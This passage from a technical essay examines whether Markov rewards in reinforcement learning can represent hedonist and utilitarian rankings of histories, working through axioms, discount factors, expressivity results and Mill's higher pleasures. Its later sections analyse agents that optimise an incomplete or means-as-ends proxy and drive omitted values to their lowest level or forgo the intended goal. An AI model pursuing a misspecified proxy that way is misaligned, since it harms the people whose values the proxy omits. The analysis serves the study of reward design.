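Here r(t) is u(t), the utility of the history that contains only t. For the other direction, suppose the equation in the theorem holds. Then u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) equals r(t) whatever h is, so it is the same for A as for B. Rearranging that equality gives the axiom.

Applying the theorem's equation repeatedly to a three-step history gives a utility of r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). Each reward is multiplied by the factors of all the steps before it. When every step has the same factor, this is the usual discounted sum.

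The rewards are unique up to a positive factor. Utilities normally form an interval scale, but here the empty history fixes the zero, just as the null episode did for intensity. We can therefore multiply every reward by 10, but we can't add 2 to each. Changing the unit doesn't affect the discount factors, because each one is a ratio between two differences in utility.

### Finding the rewards by comparing histories

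Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that computes r and γ from a ranking. It uses only the empty history, each step on its own, and each step twice in a row. With 100 kinds of step, that makes 201 histories, compared with a million possible histories of three steps.

1. Sort these histories from worst to best.
2. Find the break-even probability of each one between the worst history and the best. The algorithm tries one probability after another until it is close enough.
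3. Subtract the break-even probability of the empty history from all the others. The results are utilities with the right zero.
4. Set r(t) = u(t) and γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1.

The last formula follows from the theorem, since u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t)u(t) = (1 + γ(t))u(t).

Suppose the only steps are an hour at a concert and an hour with a headache. The histories, from worst to best, are two hours of headache, one hour of headache, nothing, one hour of concert and two hours of concert. If their break-even probabilities are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, subtracting 0.4, the probability for nothing, from each gives values of −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The reward is then 0.3 for an hour of concert and −0.2 for an hour of headache. Both have a discount factor of 1, because two hours are worth twice as much as one. If the break-even probability of one hour of concert were 0.8 instead, its reward would be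 0.4 and its discount factor 0.6/0.4 − 1 = 0.5.

The formula for γ(t) doesn't work for a neutral step, because it divides by u(t), which is 0. A designer can instead put the neutral step before a step s that isn't neutral and use γ(t) = (u(t·s) − u(t))/u(s). The algorithm also assumes that the ranking meets all five axioms, which is a bigger problem. It never compares histories that contain two different steps, so it can return rewards and discount factors that don't represent the ranking.

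### Memoryless and additive rankings

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had used conditions that are easier to judge. One is memorylessness, which means that what has already happened makes no difference to which continuation is better. Formally, A is at least as good as B exactly when t·A (t followed by A) is at least as good as t·B.

Memorylessness leads to almost the same equation. If it holds, u(A) and u(t·A) rank the possible continuations, and lotteries over them, in the same way. They are two interval scales for one ranking, so they can differ only in their zero and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. So u(t·A) = r(t) + m(t)u(A), where m(t) is a positive number. Unlike γ(t), m(t) can be greater than 1.

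Bowling and colleagues show that their axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) has no upper limit. They state this for γ(t) ≥ 0, but their proof assumes γ(t) > 0. The result fails when γ(t) = 0 because nothing after t matters, so two continuations of different value become equally good once t has happened. Their axiom allows γ(t) = 0, which is useful for marking the end of a task.

Memorylessness implies that replacing the later part of a history with something better improves the whole history, but it doesn't imply the same for the earlier part. The replacement axiom of Kahneman and colleagues covered both. Suppose morning X has a reward of 5 and a multiplier of 0.5, while morning Y has a reward of 4 and a multiplier of 1. X followed by an afternoon worth 10 has a utility of 5 + 5 = 10. Y followed by an afternoon worth 8 has a utility of 4 + 8 = 12. The first day ranks below the second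 even though its morning and afternoon are both better.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's stronger condition, additivity, rules this out. It says we can exchange one past for another in two lotteries without changing how the lotteries rank, even when that past belongs to only one of the possible outcomes. Together with the four standard axioms, it makes every multiplier equal to 1. An even chance of a history h or nothing is as good as an even chance of nothing or h. By additivity, the two lotteries stay equally good if we put t before the first outcome in each. An even chance of t·h or nothing is then as good as an even chance of t or h, so r(t) + m(t)u(h) = r(t) + u(h). If u(h) isn't 0, m(t) must be 1.

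A ranking of histories could also depend only on their first and last states. This suits chess, where a win counts the same however the player got there. A hedonist can't accept it, because a painful history and a pleasant one would be equally good if they started and ended in the same states.

### When the discount factor has to vary

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a rational ranking may need different discount factors for different steps. His ranking covers prospects, each of which consists of a state and a plan for everything the agent does from then on. He starts with a version of the four standard axioms and adds three more:

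- Two plans are equally good if they lead to the same events with the same probabilities, whatever they prescribe for situations that never arise.
- The order of two plans for what to do after an action is the same before the action as after it.
- Following a plan for more and more steps before switching to another brings the value closer and closer to that of following it forever.

The result is again a reward plus a factor times the expected value of what follows, and the reward and the factor can both depend on the current state and action.

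In Pitis's example, someone walks forever along a cliff with a high, a middle and a low path. The walker can step down one level at a time but can't climb back up. The plans have these utilities:

| Start | Step down at every chance | Wait one step, then do so | Never step down |
|---|---|---|---|
| High path | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Middle path | 80 | 70 | 0 |
| Low path | – | – | 100 |

If γ is constant, the reward for waiting one step on the middle path must be 70 − 80γ, because waiting lowers the plan's value from 80 to 70. On the high path, waiting lowers the value from 70 to 60, so the reward must be 60 − 70γ. The reward on the middle path is higher by 10 − 10γ, which is positive for any γ below 1. Staying on the middle path forever would therefore be better than staying on the high path forever, but the middle path has a utility of 0 and the high path has a utility of 50.

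Varying the discount factor solves the problem. A step along the high path can have a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5, and a step along the middle path can have a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875. If we interpret each factor as the chance of surviving the step, the high path is pleasant but dangerous, and the middle path is dull but safer.

Pitis also proves that for any constant γ below 1, some reward ranks the best policy first and gives it the correct value. In the example, the best policy is to step down at every chance. With γ = 0.9, the rewards above give that policy its correct values of 70, 80 and 100, but they assign values of −30 to staying on the high path and −20 to staying on the middle path. These rewards would lead a perfect agent to the right choice, but they don't represent the ranking.

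### Which theories pass the test

A theory passes the test if each step has a single discount factor that works whatever comes afterwards. The table shows the results for five ways of valuing a history.

| Value of a history | Discount factor of a step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total pleasure | 1 | Passes |
| Total pleasure with constant discounting | The constant factor | Passes |
| Average pleasure | Depends on how many steps follow | Fails |
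| Pleasure with a taste for variety | Depends on which steps follow | Fails |
| 1 − exp(−a × total pleasure) | exp(−ax), where x is the step's pleasure | Passes if no step is painful |

If the value of a history is its average intensity, putting an hour at intensity x before n hours with an average of m gives a new value of x/(n + 1) + m × n/(n + 1). The discount factor would therefore have to depend on how many hours follow, with 1/2 for one hour and 2/3 for two. Adding the same hour to the start of two histories can also reverse their ranking. One hour at intensity 6 has a higher average than ten hours at intensity 5, but after a neutral hour the averages are 3 and about 4.5. The problem disappears if all histories are equally long, because the average and the total then give the same ranking.

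This problem does not arise for the long-run average reward of a policy that never ends. Bowling and colleagues prove that if one policy has a higher long-run average than another, its expected running total eventually moves ahead and stays there, so an undiscounted reward ranks the two correctly. After 1,000 days, for example, a policy that earns 3 a day overtakes one that starts with 1,000 and earns 2 a day.

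Suppose someone values variety. An hour in a museum (a) has a utility of 10, and an hour in a park (b) has a utility of 8. Two hours in the museum have a utility of 15, and the museum followed by the park has a utility of 18. The museum is better than the park by 2 on its own, but after an hour in the museum, a second hour there is worse than an hour in the park by 3. The discount factor γ(a) would have to be the ratio of these differences, −3/2 = −1.5, but the axiom doesn't allow negative factors.

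The algorithm would not detect this because it uses only u(a) and u(aa) to calculate γ(a) = 15/10 − 1 = 0.5. With that factor, the museum followed by the park would be worth 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 14 instead of 18.

**Exponential caution.** Let S be the total pleasure in a history and let u = 1 − exp(−aS), where exp(y) means e to the power y and the positive number a sets how cautious the person is. If we put a step with pleasure x in front,

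u(t·h) = 1 − exp(−a(x + S)) = [1 − exp(−ax)] + exp(−ax)[1 − exp(−aS)]

This has the form the theorem requires, with r(t) = 1 − exp(−ax) and γ(t) = exp(−ax). With a = 0.05, receiving 10 units for certain has a utility of 0.39, while a 50% chance of 24 units has an expected utility of 0.35, so the person declines the gamble. A varying discount factor can therefore represent caution about risk, which an undiscounted sum of pleasures cannot.

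The discount factor here depends on the number of units in a step and doesn't reflect a preference for earlier pleasures. A step with 10 units has a factor of 0.61, and one with 24 units has a factor of 0.30. The order of the steps doesn't change the total, since taking the 10 first gives 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.70 = 0.82 and taking the 24 first gives 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.39 = 0.82.

Pain raises the factor above 1. An hour at intensity −4 has a factor of exp(0.2), or about 1.22, which Bowling and colleagues' axiom excludes but memorylessness allows. The economists Richard Meyer and Larry Epstein had argued against such factors. If a step with a factor above 1 can occur any number of times before something of value, the utility grows without limit, which contradicts their assumption that utilities are bounded. Pitis replies that the repetition may be impossible, just as nobody can play the same opening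 move forever in chess. He also changes the cliff example so that a step along the high path has a factor of 1.2, but the walker has a 50% chance of slipping to the middle path. Trying to stay up still has a finite value, 182.5, because 1.2 × 0.5 is less than 1.

Prolonged pain may not meet that condition. Suppose an illness has an intensity of −4 and a 90% chance of continuing after each hour, with no limit on how long it can last. Since 0.9 × 1.22 is greater than 1, its expected utility is minus infinity. The illness lasts ten hours on average, yet the cautious person would accept a million hours of the same pain for certain to avoid it. This is a good reason for a hedonist to reject exponential caution about pain, even if the reward formula can accommodate it.

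### Recording the past in the state

A theory that fails the test may pass once the state includes the relevant part of the past. In the variety example, recording the last activity is enough. An hour in the museum earns 10 at the start but 5 straight after another hour there, and an hour in the park earns 8. With a discount factor of 1, the totals are 15 and 18, as required. For the rising and falling hours, we can record the previous hour's intensity and add 0.5 to the reward whenever the intensity goes up. The rising hours then total 1 + 2.5 + 3.5 = 7 and the falling hours total 6.

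As with John's beer and football, the second hour in the museum may add only 5 because the visitor enjoys it less. Total pleasure then passes the test if we label each step by how intense the pleasure feels, although an agent must still remember the first hour to predict how pleasant the second will be. If the second hour feels just as good as the first but still adds only 5, variety has value in itself under this ranking, which a hedonist would deny.

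The record can also be a label that changes when certain events occur. Bowling and colleagues mention using a finite-state machine, which has a fixed list of conditions and rules for moving between them. Computer scientists call such a machine a reward machine when it sets rewards. To represent the value of keeping promises, for example, it needs only the conditions "no promise outstanding" and "promise outstanding". Missing an appointment then earns −20 if a promise is outstanding and 0 if not.

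A finite list of conditions can't record a running total that may grow without limit. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add a number to the state for this purpose. They call it the stock. Without discounting, the stock is the sum of all rewards so far, plus any initial amount that the designer chooses. To maximise the expected value of some function f of the total, the designer can set each step's reward to

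f(stock after the step) − f(stock before the step)

The subtraction is the same as before, but the reward now depends on one number instead of the whole past. Suppose the person who averages the square root of total pleasure already has 8 units. A certain 10 more units gives a reward of √18 − √8, or about 1.41. A 50% chance of 24 more units gives an expected reward of half of √32 − √8, which is the same, so the two options are equally good, as they were when we compared whole histories.

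Without the stock, step-by-step planning methods for undiscounted tasks of limited length can handle only exponential functions of the total, a result Ávila Pires and colleagues attribute to Marthe and colleagues. The plain total is the limiting case as the caution parameter a approaches zero.

Discounting limits which functions can serve as f. The stock must be divided by γ after each step to keep past and future rewards in the same units. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 10 now becomes a stock of 20 at the next step, because new rewards then count half as much from today's point of view. This rescaling must not change the ranking, so some number α must satisfy f(γc) = αf(c) + (1 − α)f(0) for every stock c. The square root meets this condition with α = √γ, but the bounded utility 100x/(x + 100) works with the stock only when γ is 1. For discounted tasks with no last step, the theorem also limits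 how steep f can be, which rules out the square root because it is infinitely steep at zero.

The stock can also represent needs. Suppose someone is 3 units short of the water they need, each glass provides 2 units, and f is minus the distance from having exactly enough. The first glass takes the stock from −3 to −1 and earns a reward of 2. The second takes it from −1 to 1 and earns 0, and the third earns −2. According to Ávila Pires and colleagues, this reward matches one that Keramati and Gutkin designed in 2011 for animals that keep their internal state near a target. Ávila Pires and colleagues also trained a single agent to reach different scores in the video game Pong, using the stock to specify the target score.

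### Variance penalties

Some people who dislike risk would subtract from the average total a penalty for variance, which measures how widely the possible totals are spread around that average. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1 and the variance is 0. The second policy scores higher when the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, but the agent must remember the first number to follow it.

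Bowling and colleagues blame the fifth axiom and say that a larger state overcomes the problem. This is true of the single task, because a designer who records the running total can reward the agent for ending at exactly 1. But the variance penalty also violates independence. If the penalty is 3 times the variance, a certain total of 1 scores 1, while an even chance of 1 or 2 scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Now suppose a coin toss gives one of these options on heads and a total of 3 on tails. The toss with the certain 1 scores −1 and the toss with the gamble scores 0.19, so the order reverses.

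Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that no reward can represent an objective that isn't an expected utility, even when the state includes the stock. Adding the stock therefore can't turn the variance penalty into a reward that works for all tasks. This matters little to a utilitarian, because the penalty can make an agent prefer a certain 1 unit of pleasure to an even chance of 1 or 2, which is never worse and sometimes better. Such an agent gives up pleasure only to make its results more consistent.

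### The cost of memory

Every item in the record multiplies the number of possible states. With ten activities, remembering the last one multiplies it by about 10, the last three by about 1,000 and the last twenty by about 10²⁰. With a record that long, an agent that learns about each state separately would rarely see the same one twice. A running total requires far fewer states. If a task has 100 steps with whole-number rewards from 0 to 10, the total has only 1,001 possible values, while there are about 10¹⁰⁴ possible reward sequences.

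Pitis describes the least that an agent has to remember. Two pasts can share a state if they end in the same situation and the agent would rank everything it might do next in the same way after either one. An agent that maximises total pleasure can therefore use one state for all pasts that end in the same situation. But an agent that maximises the expected square root of the total needs different states for pasts with different totals, so it may need infinitely many.

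If the state contains the whole history, a Markov reward can represent any utility function over histories, because we can set the reward for each step to the utility of the history after that step minus the utility before it. The claim that a Markov reward can represent a theory of value therefore means little until we know what the state contains.

It also matters whether the agent has access to the record. A designer might track the agent's last activity and use it to calculate the right reward, 10 or 5, for each hour in the museum, without showing the agent the record. If the agent couldn't remember its last activity, it would receive correct rewards but wouldn't know, when choosing, whether the next hour in the museum would earn 10 or 5.

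## Checking whether a reward yields the intended choices

If the environment is fixed and the designer already knows which policies are acceptable, the reward only has to lead an agent to one of them and doesn't have to rank every lottery over histories. Anyone can then check a proposed reward by calculating each policy's value under it.

In 2021, Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied this problem by imagining a designer, Alice, who can convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, only through a Markov reward. The environment has finitely many states and actions and a given discount factor. Alice can describe her task in three ways:

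- **A set of acceptable policies.** All of them must tie for the highest value, and every other policy must have a lower one.
- **A partial ordering of policies.** Alice ranks some pairs of policies and may leave other pairs unranked. The values must agree with every ranking she gives.
- **A partial ordering of histories of a fixed length.** The returns must agree with it in the same way.

The orderings are useful because an agent may never find the best policy. Telling Bob only to reach a goal quickly doesn't settle whether standing still is better than walking into a fire.

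Abel and colleagues prove that for each kind of task, there are cases with no suitable Markov reward. In some of these cases, letting Alice also choose the discount factor doesn't help. In a later review, Abel and Ho overstate the result, as if every finite environment had a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can express. This is false for an environment with a single state, where a policy is just a choice of action, so Alice can give the acceptable actions a reward of 1 and the others 0.

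### Solving a small example

Suppose the state alternates between morning and evening, starting with morning, and a person can walk or read in each. With a discount factor of 0.5 per step, mornings have a total weight of 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3, and evenings have a total weight of 1/2 + 1/8 + … = 2/3. Let a and b be the rewards for walking and reading in the morning, and c and d those for walking and reading in the evening.

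| Morning | Evening | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | Read | (4a + 2d)/3 |
| Walk | Walk | (4a + 2c)/3 |
| Read | Read | (4b + 2d)/3 |
| Read | Walk | (4b + 2c)/3 |

Suppose only the first policy is acceptable. The method compares it with its fringe, the policies that differ from it in exactly one state. Here the fringe consists of walking twice and reading twice. The method looks for rewards that make the smallest lead over the fringe, ε (epsilon), as large as possible. We limit the rewards to between 0 and 1, since otherwise we could increase ε forever by multiplying every reward. The problem is to maximise ε subject to

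(4a + 2d)/3 ≥ (4a + 2c)/3 + ε

(4a + 2d)/3 ≥ (4b + 2d)/3 + ε

The first condition simplifies to 2(d − c)/3 ≥ ε, and the second to 4(a − b)/3 ≥ ε. Since d − c can't exceed 1, ε can't exceed 2/3. Setting a and d to 1 and b and c to 0 allows ε to equal 2/3. The four policies are then worth 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0, in the order of the table.

The method never compared the first policy with the last. That comparison was unnecessary because any policy that isn't optimal can be improved by changing its action in a single state.

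This is a linear program, since the goal and all the conditions are linear in the unknown numbers, so a computer can solve it efficiently. If the largest ε is positive, the solution gives a suitable reward, and if it is 0, no suitable reward exists. Abel and colleagues prove that similar programs can determine whether a suitable reward exists for all three kinds of task in polynomial time, provided that rewards can be any real number. If the rewards must come from a short list, like the five levels in JEREMY, a version of the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every large case.

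### Two tasks that no Markov reward can express

Now suppose both alternating policies are acceptable, because the person should do different things in the morning and the evening. The program needs a further condition that the two policies are equally good:

(4a + 2d)/3 = (4b + 2c)/3

This implies that 4(a − b)/3 and 2(d − c)/3 add up to 0. But the earlier conditions require each of them to be at least ε, so ε can't be positive.

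Abel and colleagues also consider a looser requirement, under which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each is better than every unacceptable one. Sometimes a reward can meet this requirement when none can meet the stricter one. For example, if every policy except reading twice is acceptable, any reward that makes the three acceptable policies equally good makes reading twice just as good too. But a reward of 1 for walking and 0 for reading meets the looser requirement, because the acceptable policies are worth 2, 4/3 and 2/3, while reading twice is worth 0.

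Even under the looser requirement, no reward can give both alternating policies higher values than walking twice and reading twice. The values of the two alternating policies add up to (4a + 4b + 2c + 2d)/3, and so do the values of the other two.

Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to their fifth axiom, which says that what happens in the morning can't reverse the ranking of two evenings. Here it does, because an evening of reading is better than a walk if the morning was spent walking, but worse if the morning was spent reading. The reward failed to represent a taste for variety for the same reason.

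A ranking by total pleasure can seem to have this form when the state leaves out something that affects pleasure. Suppose a patient can take either of two painkillers in the morning and either in the evening, and taking the same one twice causes nausea. The best policies are then the two that alternate. A state that records only the time of day omits the drug already in the patient's body. Adding that drug to the state solves the problem, as recording the last activity did for the museum visitor.

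The other counterexample concerns situations that never arise. Suppose a person at home can stay there or go to a lake, where they can rescue or ignore a drowning swimmer. Alice accepts only the policy of staying at home but rescuing the swimmer if at the lake. The policy of staying at home but ignoring the swimmer if at the lake leads to the same history, because the person never reaches the lake. The two policies have the same value under any reward, so the program's condition becomes 0 ≥ ε.

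Bowling and colleagues exclude this task by assuming that we judge policies only by the histories they make likely. A utilitarian who judges policies by their consequences has no reason to prefer one of these policies to the other. If other people feel safer because they know the person would attempt a rescue, the histories differ, and the reward can include their feelings. Someone who thinks a willingness to rescue is good even if it never affects anyone can't express that view with this kind of reward.

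### Experiments with random tasks

Abel and colleagues also tested how often a suitable reward exists. Their standard environment had four states and three actions, which allows 3⁴ = 81 policies. They varied the number of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount factor, how unpredictable the effects of actions were, and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and ran the linear program on each.

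In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The proportion that had one was higher under the looser requirement and fell as the acceptable policies became more varied. The counterexamples therefore aren't rare, but these results are weak evidence about utilitarian tasks. A utilitarian ranks policies by expected total pleasure rather than choosing acceptable ones at random, and that ranking guarantees that a suitable reward exists if the state is detailed enough.

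In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a small grid containing a goal and a fire. Each move had a 35% chance of slipping sideways. The usual reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the fire. Under the two acceptable policies, the agent was more cautious than this reward required. Next to the fire, it relied on slips to make progress instead of moving in a direction that might end in the fire.

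Over 50 runs, agents trained on a reward from the linear program quickly learned one of the two acceptable policies, while agents trained on the usual reward learned a policy slightly different from both. The speed isn't surprising, because the designed reward already contained a lot of information about what to do. Bowling and colleagues object more generally that if the goal is simply to behave in a certain way, the agent has little left to work out. A utilitarian usually knows what makes outcomes good and wants the agent to discover which policy produces such outcomes.

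### Orderings of all the policies

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, want a reward to rank every policy correctly, not just identify the best one, because agents in complex environments often end up with a suboptimal policy.

They first consider several rewards at once, such as one for each person's pleasure. They prove that if a single Markov reward can reproduce an ordering based on their expected returns, some weighted sum of the separate rewards can too. The result resembles Harsanyi's theorem but needs its own proof because Harsanyi considered every lottery over outcomes, while an agent can only bring about the lotteries its environment allows.

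A utilitarian sum across people passes this test, but most other ways of combining their pleasures fail. Suppose an agent gives 1 unit of pleasure to either Peter or Paul at every step, with a discount factor of 0.9. Always choosing Peter gives him 10 units and Paul 0, always choosing Paul does the reverse, and tossing a fair coin at each step gives each an expected 5. If we rank policies by the smaller of the two expected totals, the coin is best. But under any Markov reward, the coin policy's value is the average of the other two policies' values, so it can't be higher than both.

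Minimum standards cause a similar problem. Suppose the agent should maximise Peter's expected pleasure as long as Paul's is at least 4. An outcome that gives Peter 6 and Paul 4 is then better than one that gives Peter 9 and Paul 3. If we mix each with an equal chance of 0 for Peter and 10 for Paul, their expected pleasures become 3 and 7 in the first case, and 4.5 and 6.5 in the second. Both now meet the standard, so the second is better. Bowling and colleagues use a similar reversal to show that such standards violate independence.

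Skalse and Abate's second result limits the attitudes to risk that a reward can express. If two Markov rewards have the same constant discount factor of at least 0.5 and rank all endless histories in the same order, one return must be a positive multiple of the other, plus a constant. If such a reward ranks histories by discounted total pleasure when outcomes are certain, it must therefore rank lotteries by expected discounted pleasure, as Bernoulli's hypothesis requires, and cannot be risk-averse about that total.

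This result rules out exponential caution, which passed the test in the previous chapter because the discount factor there could vary from step to step. Another exception is a tree-shaped environment, in which each state can be reached by only one route. Each state then records the whole past, so a designer can represent caution. But the designer must know the environment in detail, and the same reward may lead to different behaviour in other environments.

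Skalse and Abate's third class is modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start", which an agent can obey without ever returning. In any single environment, a designer can work out which states allow a return and reward the agent accordingly. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward works in every environment, unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. This is a problem for someone who values freedom for its own sake, but hedonists can mostly avoid it because they value open options for the pleasure that people may later get from them.

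Abel and colleagues prove that even a task about what actually happens may have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them.

Other ways of specifying goals have limits too. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 of them. One counts as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ordering of policies that the other can. For example, linear temporal logic states a condition on the whole history, such as "nobody is ever in agony", and ranks policies by the probability of meeting it. Reward machines and long-run average rewards can each express some tasks that this logic can't, and vice versa. A few very general methods can express everything that the methods ranked below them can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect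 that no practical algorithm can optimise them in general.

### What an incomplete reward costs

A reward can also fail because the designer leaves out a relevant factor, such as duration. Suppose each experience gets a single reward equal to its intensity. One hour at intensity 5 then gets a reward of 5, and four hours at intensity 3 get a reward of 3, so the agent chooses the single hour. The person gets 5 units of pleasure instead of 12.

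The same omission can do more harm when the experiences are painful. An hour at −5 gets a reward of −5 and ten hours at −3 get a reward of −3, so the agent chooses the ten hours, with a total of −30 instead of −5. The loss has no upper limit if the milder pain can last for any length of time.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives an older theoretical result that explains when such losses have no limit. Its model describes the world by a list of attributes that people value, and improving any of them uses part of a limited budget. The agent's objective, called a proxy, includes only some of these attributes. The paper proves that if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level.

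That may be harmless if the lowest level isn't very bad. A second theorem gives the condition for unlimited harm: for every level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world too far in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. If this condition holds and the missing attributes can fall far enough, maximising any incomplete proxy that increases with its attributes eventually lowers utility below any given level. If the condition doesn't hold, this result isn't guaranteed for at least one incomplete proxy.

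For example, let x be Peter's pleasure and y Paul's, and suppose the budget limits eˣ + eʸ to at most 20. The highest possible total is about 4.6, when each has about 2.3. An agent that maximises only Peter's pleasure can raise it from 2.94 to just under 3.00 by lowering Paul's from 0 to −10. The total then falls from 2.94 to about −7, and it keeps falling as the agent pursues ever smaller gains for Peter.

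Optimizing an incomplete proxy can raise total value at first and then lower it below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content and has four goals: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four levels, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the levels start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. Optimizing a proxy that includes only the first two goals may first move the site to 5, 5, 5 and 5, which has the highest possible total, 20. Further optimization then moves it to about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where the total is 14.1.

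One remedy is to stop the agent from changing anything the proxy leaves out. Another is to keep revising the proxy so that it includes the attributes whose improvement currently adds the most value for the resources used. At the start these are revenue and engagement, but once all four levels reach 5, no trade between them adds value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two remedies leads to the best state if each further increase in an attribute adds less value and takes more resources than the last. The first remedy is difficult in practice because the designer may not know everything the proxy omits.

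### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Adding something to a reward can be as damaging as leaving something out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a reward that gives some credit for reaching a state that is useful only as a means to something else. Suppose earning money is mildly unpleasant, with a value of −1 per step. After one step of earning, a person can spend the money on a pleasure with a value of 1,000, but must then wait 998 neutral steps before earning again. Each 1,000-step cycle totals 999, or about 1 per step.

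Now suppose the designer assigns a reward of 50 to each step of earning, because money leads to pleasure. Earning forever then yields an average reward of 50 per step, while a full cycle yields (50 + 1,000)/1,000 = 1.05. The agent therefore never spends anything, and the average pleasure falls from about 1 to −1.

A designer could make this mistake with Bentham's fecundity. Adding later pleasures to the reward for the act that leads to them counts those pleasures twice, because the reward formula already counts them when they arrive. Repeating the act can then earn more reward than enjoying its results.

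### When a loss is a catastrophe

The size of a loss depends on what we compare it with. Fluri and colleagues (2025) found that a learned reward can fit its training data well and still lead to a poor policy. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reports that Fluri and colleagues measured how far a policy falls short of the best one as a fraction of the gap between the best and the worst. If the only options are 5 and 12 units of pleasure, choosing 5 gets the worst possible score, although the person still gains 5 units.

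Marklund and colleagues propose two other points of comparison. The baseline value is what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value is what we would expect from a history that has nothing to do with what people want, which they define as the history a very short computer program would describe. In the building game Minecraft, such a history might consist of random blocks or empty space in place of a city. If V is the agent's expected value, its performance is catastrophic to degree η (eta), between 0 and 1, when

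V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

They calculate both values for a 48-by-48 grid on which people gradually move towards a desirable square. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the state people have already reached and 3.7 from the improvements they would go on to make. The orthogonal value is 0, so an agent with an expected value of 3.9 or less would undo at least half the benefit. Changing the unit or zero of the rewards doesn't affect this degree, because it changes all the values in the inequality in the same way.

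The definition makes sense only if the baseline value is higher than the orthogonal value. Marklund and colleagues expect this in realistic cases and describe the exceptions as contrived. But for a hedonist, whether the baseline is higher depends on how much pleasure and pain the world contains. An empty world has a value of 0, so if the future would otherwise contain more pain than pleasure, the baseline is below 0 and emptying the world would count as an improvement.

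## Values that no single number can rank

Recording more of the past in the state fixed several of the failures described so far, but it can't help when a theory of value violates one of the four axioms of expected utility. In that case, no assignment of numbers to whole histories ranks lotteries correctly by expected value. Some theories violate continuity by ranking one kind of value above any amount of another. Others violate completeness by leaving some pairs of options unranked.

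### Mill's higher pleasures

John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that the quality of a pleasure matters as well as its quantity. He considered one pleasure higher than another if people who know both well would not give it up "for any quantity of the other pleasure which their nature is capable of". He ranked the pleasures of the intellect, the feelings and the imagination above those of mere sensation.

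Many readers take this to mean that higher pleasures have lexical priority. The term comes from dictionaries, which sort words by first letter and use the second only to break ties. On this view, a minute of philosophy ranks above any number of hours of drinking coffee, and coffee matters only when the amounts of philosophy are equal.

Critics have long doubted that Mill could hold that pleasures differ in quality and remain a hedonist. *Bentham and Mill on the "Quality" of Pleasures* (Vergara, 2011) quotes two of them. Alexander Bain saw no difference of quality between pleasures. G. E. Moore argued that if quality counts, something other than pleasure must be good.

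Vergara replies that Mill used "quality" as a neutral label for every property of a thing except its quantity. A gallon of wine differs from a gallon of water in quality, but this doesn't imply that either is better. Among feelings, duration and intensity are quantities, while nuance, balance and delicacy are qualities. These qualities can make a calm feeling more pleasant than an intense one, so counting them doesn't introduce a second standard of value. A reward that measures how good a moment feels, and not just how intense the feeling is, would already include them.

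This answers Moore, but it doesn't settle whether the priority is strict, because the words "which their nature is capable of" allow a weaker reading. Suppose a person could enjoy at most 50,000 hours of coffee in a lifetime, at 1 unit an hour, and 5,000 hours of philosophy, at 11 units an hour. They would not give up all their philosophy for all the coffee they could ever enjoy, because 55,000 is more than 50,000. But they would exchange one hour of philosophy for twelve of coffee. A plain sum of rewards represents this person's preferences.

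The weaker reading also fits how people live. Under strict priority, someone who enjoys both philosophy and coffee should never spend a minute on coffee that could have gone to philosophy, unless the coffee leads to more philosophy later.

If strict priority applied across a whole society, one reader's pleasure in poetry would outrank the pleasure of any number of people playing push-pin, a children's game. According to Vergara, Bentham wrote that, prejudice apart, push-pin has the same value as music and poetry, and is more valuable if it gives more pleasure. He never wrote the famous maxim that push-pin is as good as poetry when the quantity of pleasure is equal. He added that everybody can play push-pin, while only a few people enjoy poetry. If 1,000 players get 1 unit of pleasure each and 50 readers get 10 each, push-pin gives more pleasure in total, 1,000 units to 500.

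### Debreu's theorem

The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no assignment of real numbers can reproduce a lexical order on pairs of real numbers. Here the pair (h, l) means h hours of higher pleasure and l hours of lower pleasure. For each h, (h, 1) must get a higher number than (h, 0), so the two numbers bound an interval. Every pair with a larger h ranks above both, so the intervals for different values of h can't overlap. But h has uncountably many values, and only countably many non-overlapping intervals fit on the real line, which is also why numbers failed for endless streams.

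The argument requires h to vary continuously. If higher pleasure came only in whole hours, we could give each pair the number h + l/(l + 1). An hour of philosophy would get 1, and a million hours of coffee would get about 0.999999. This formula puts all outcomes in the right order when there is no uncertainty about which outcome will occur.

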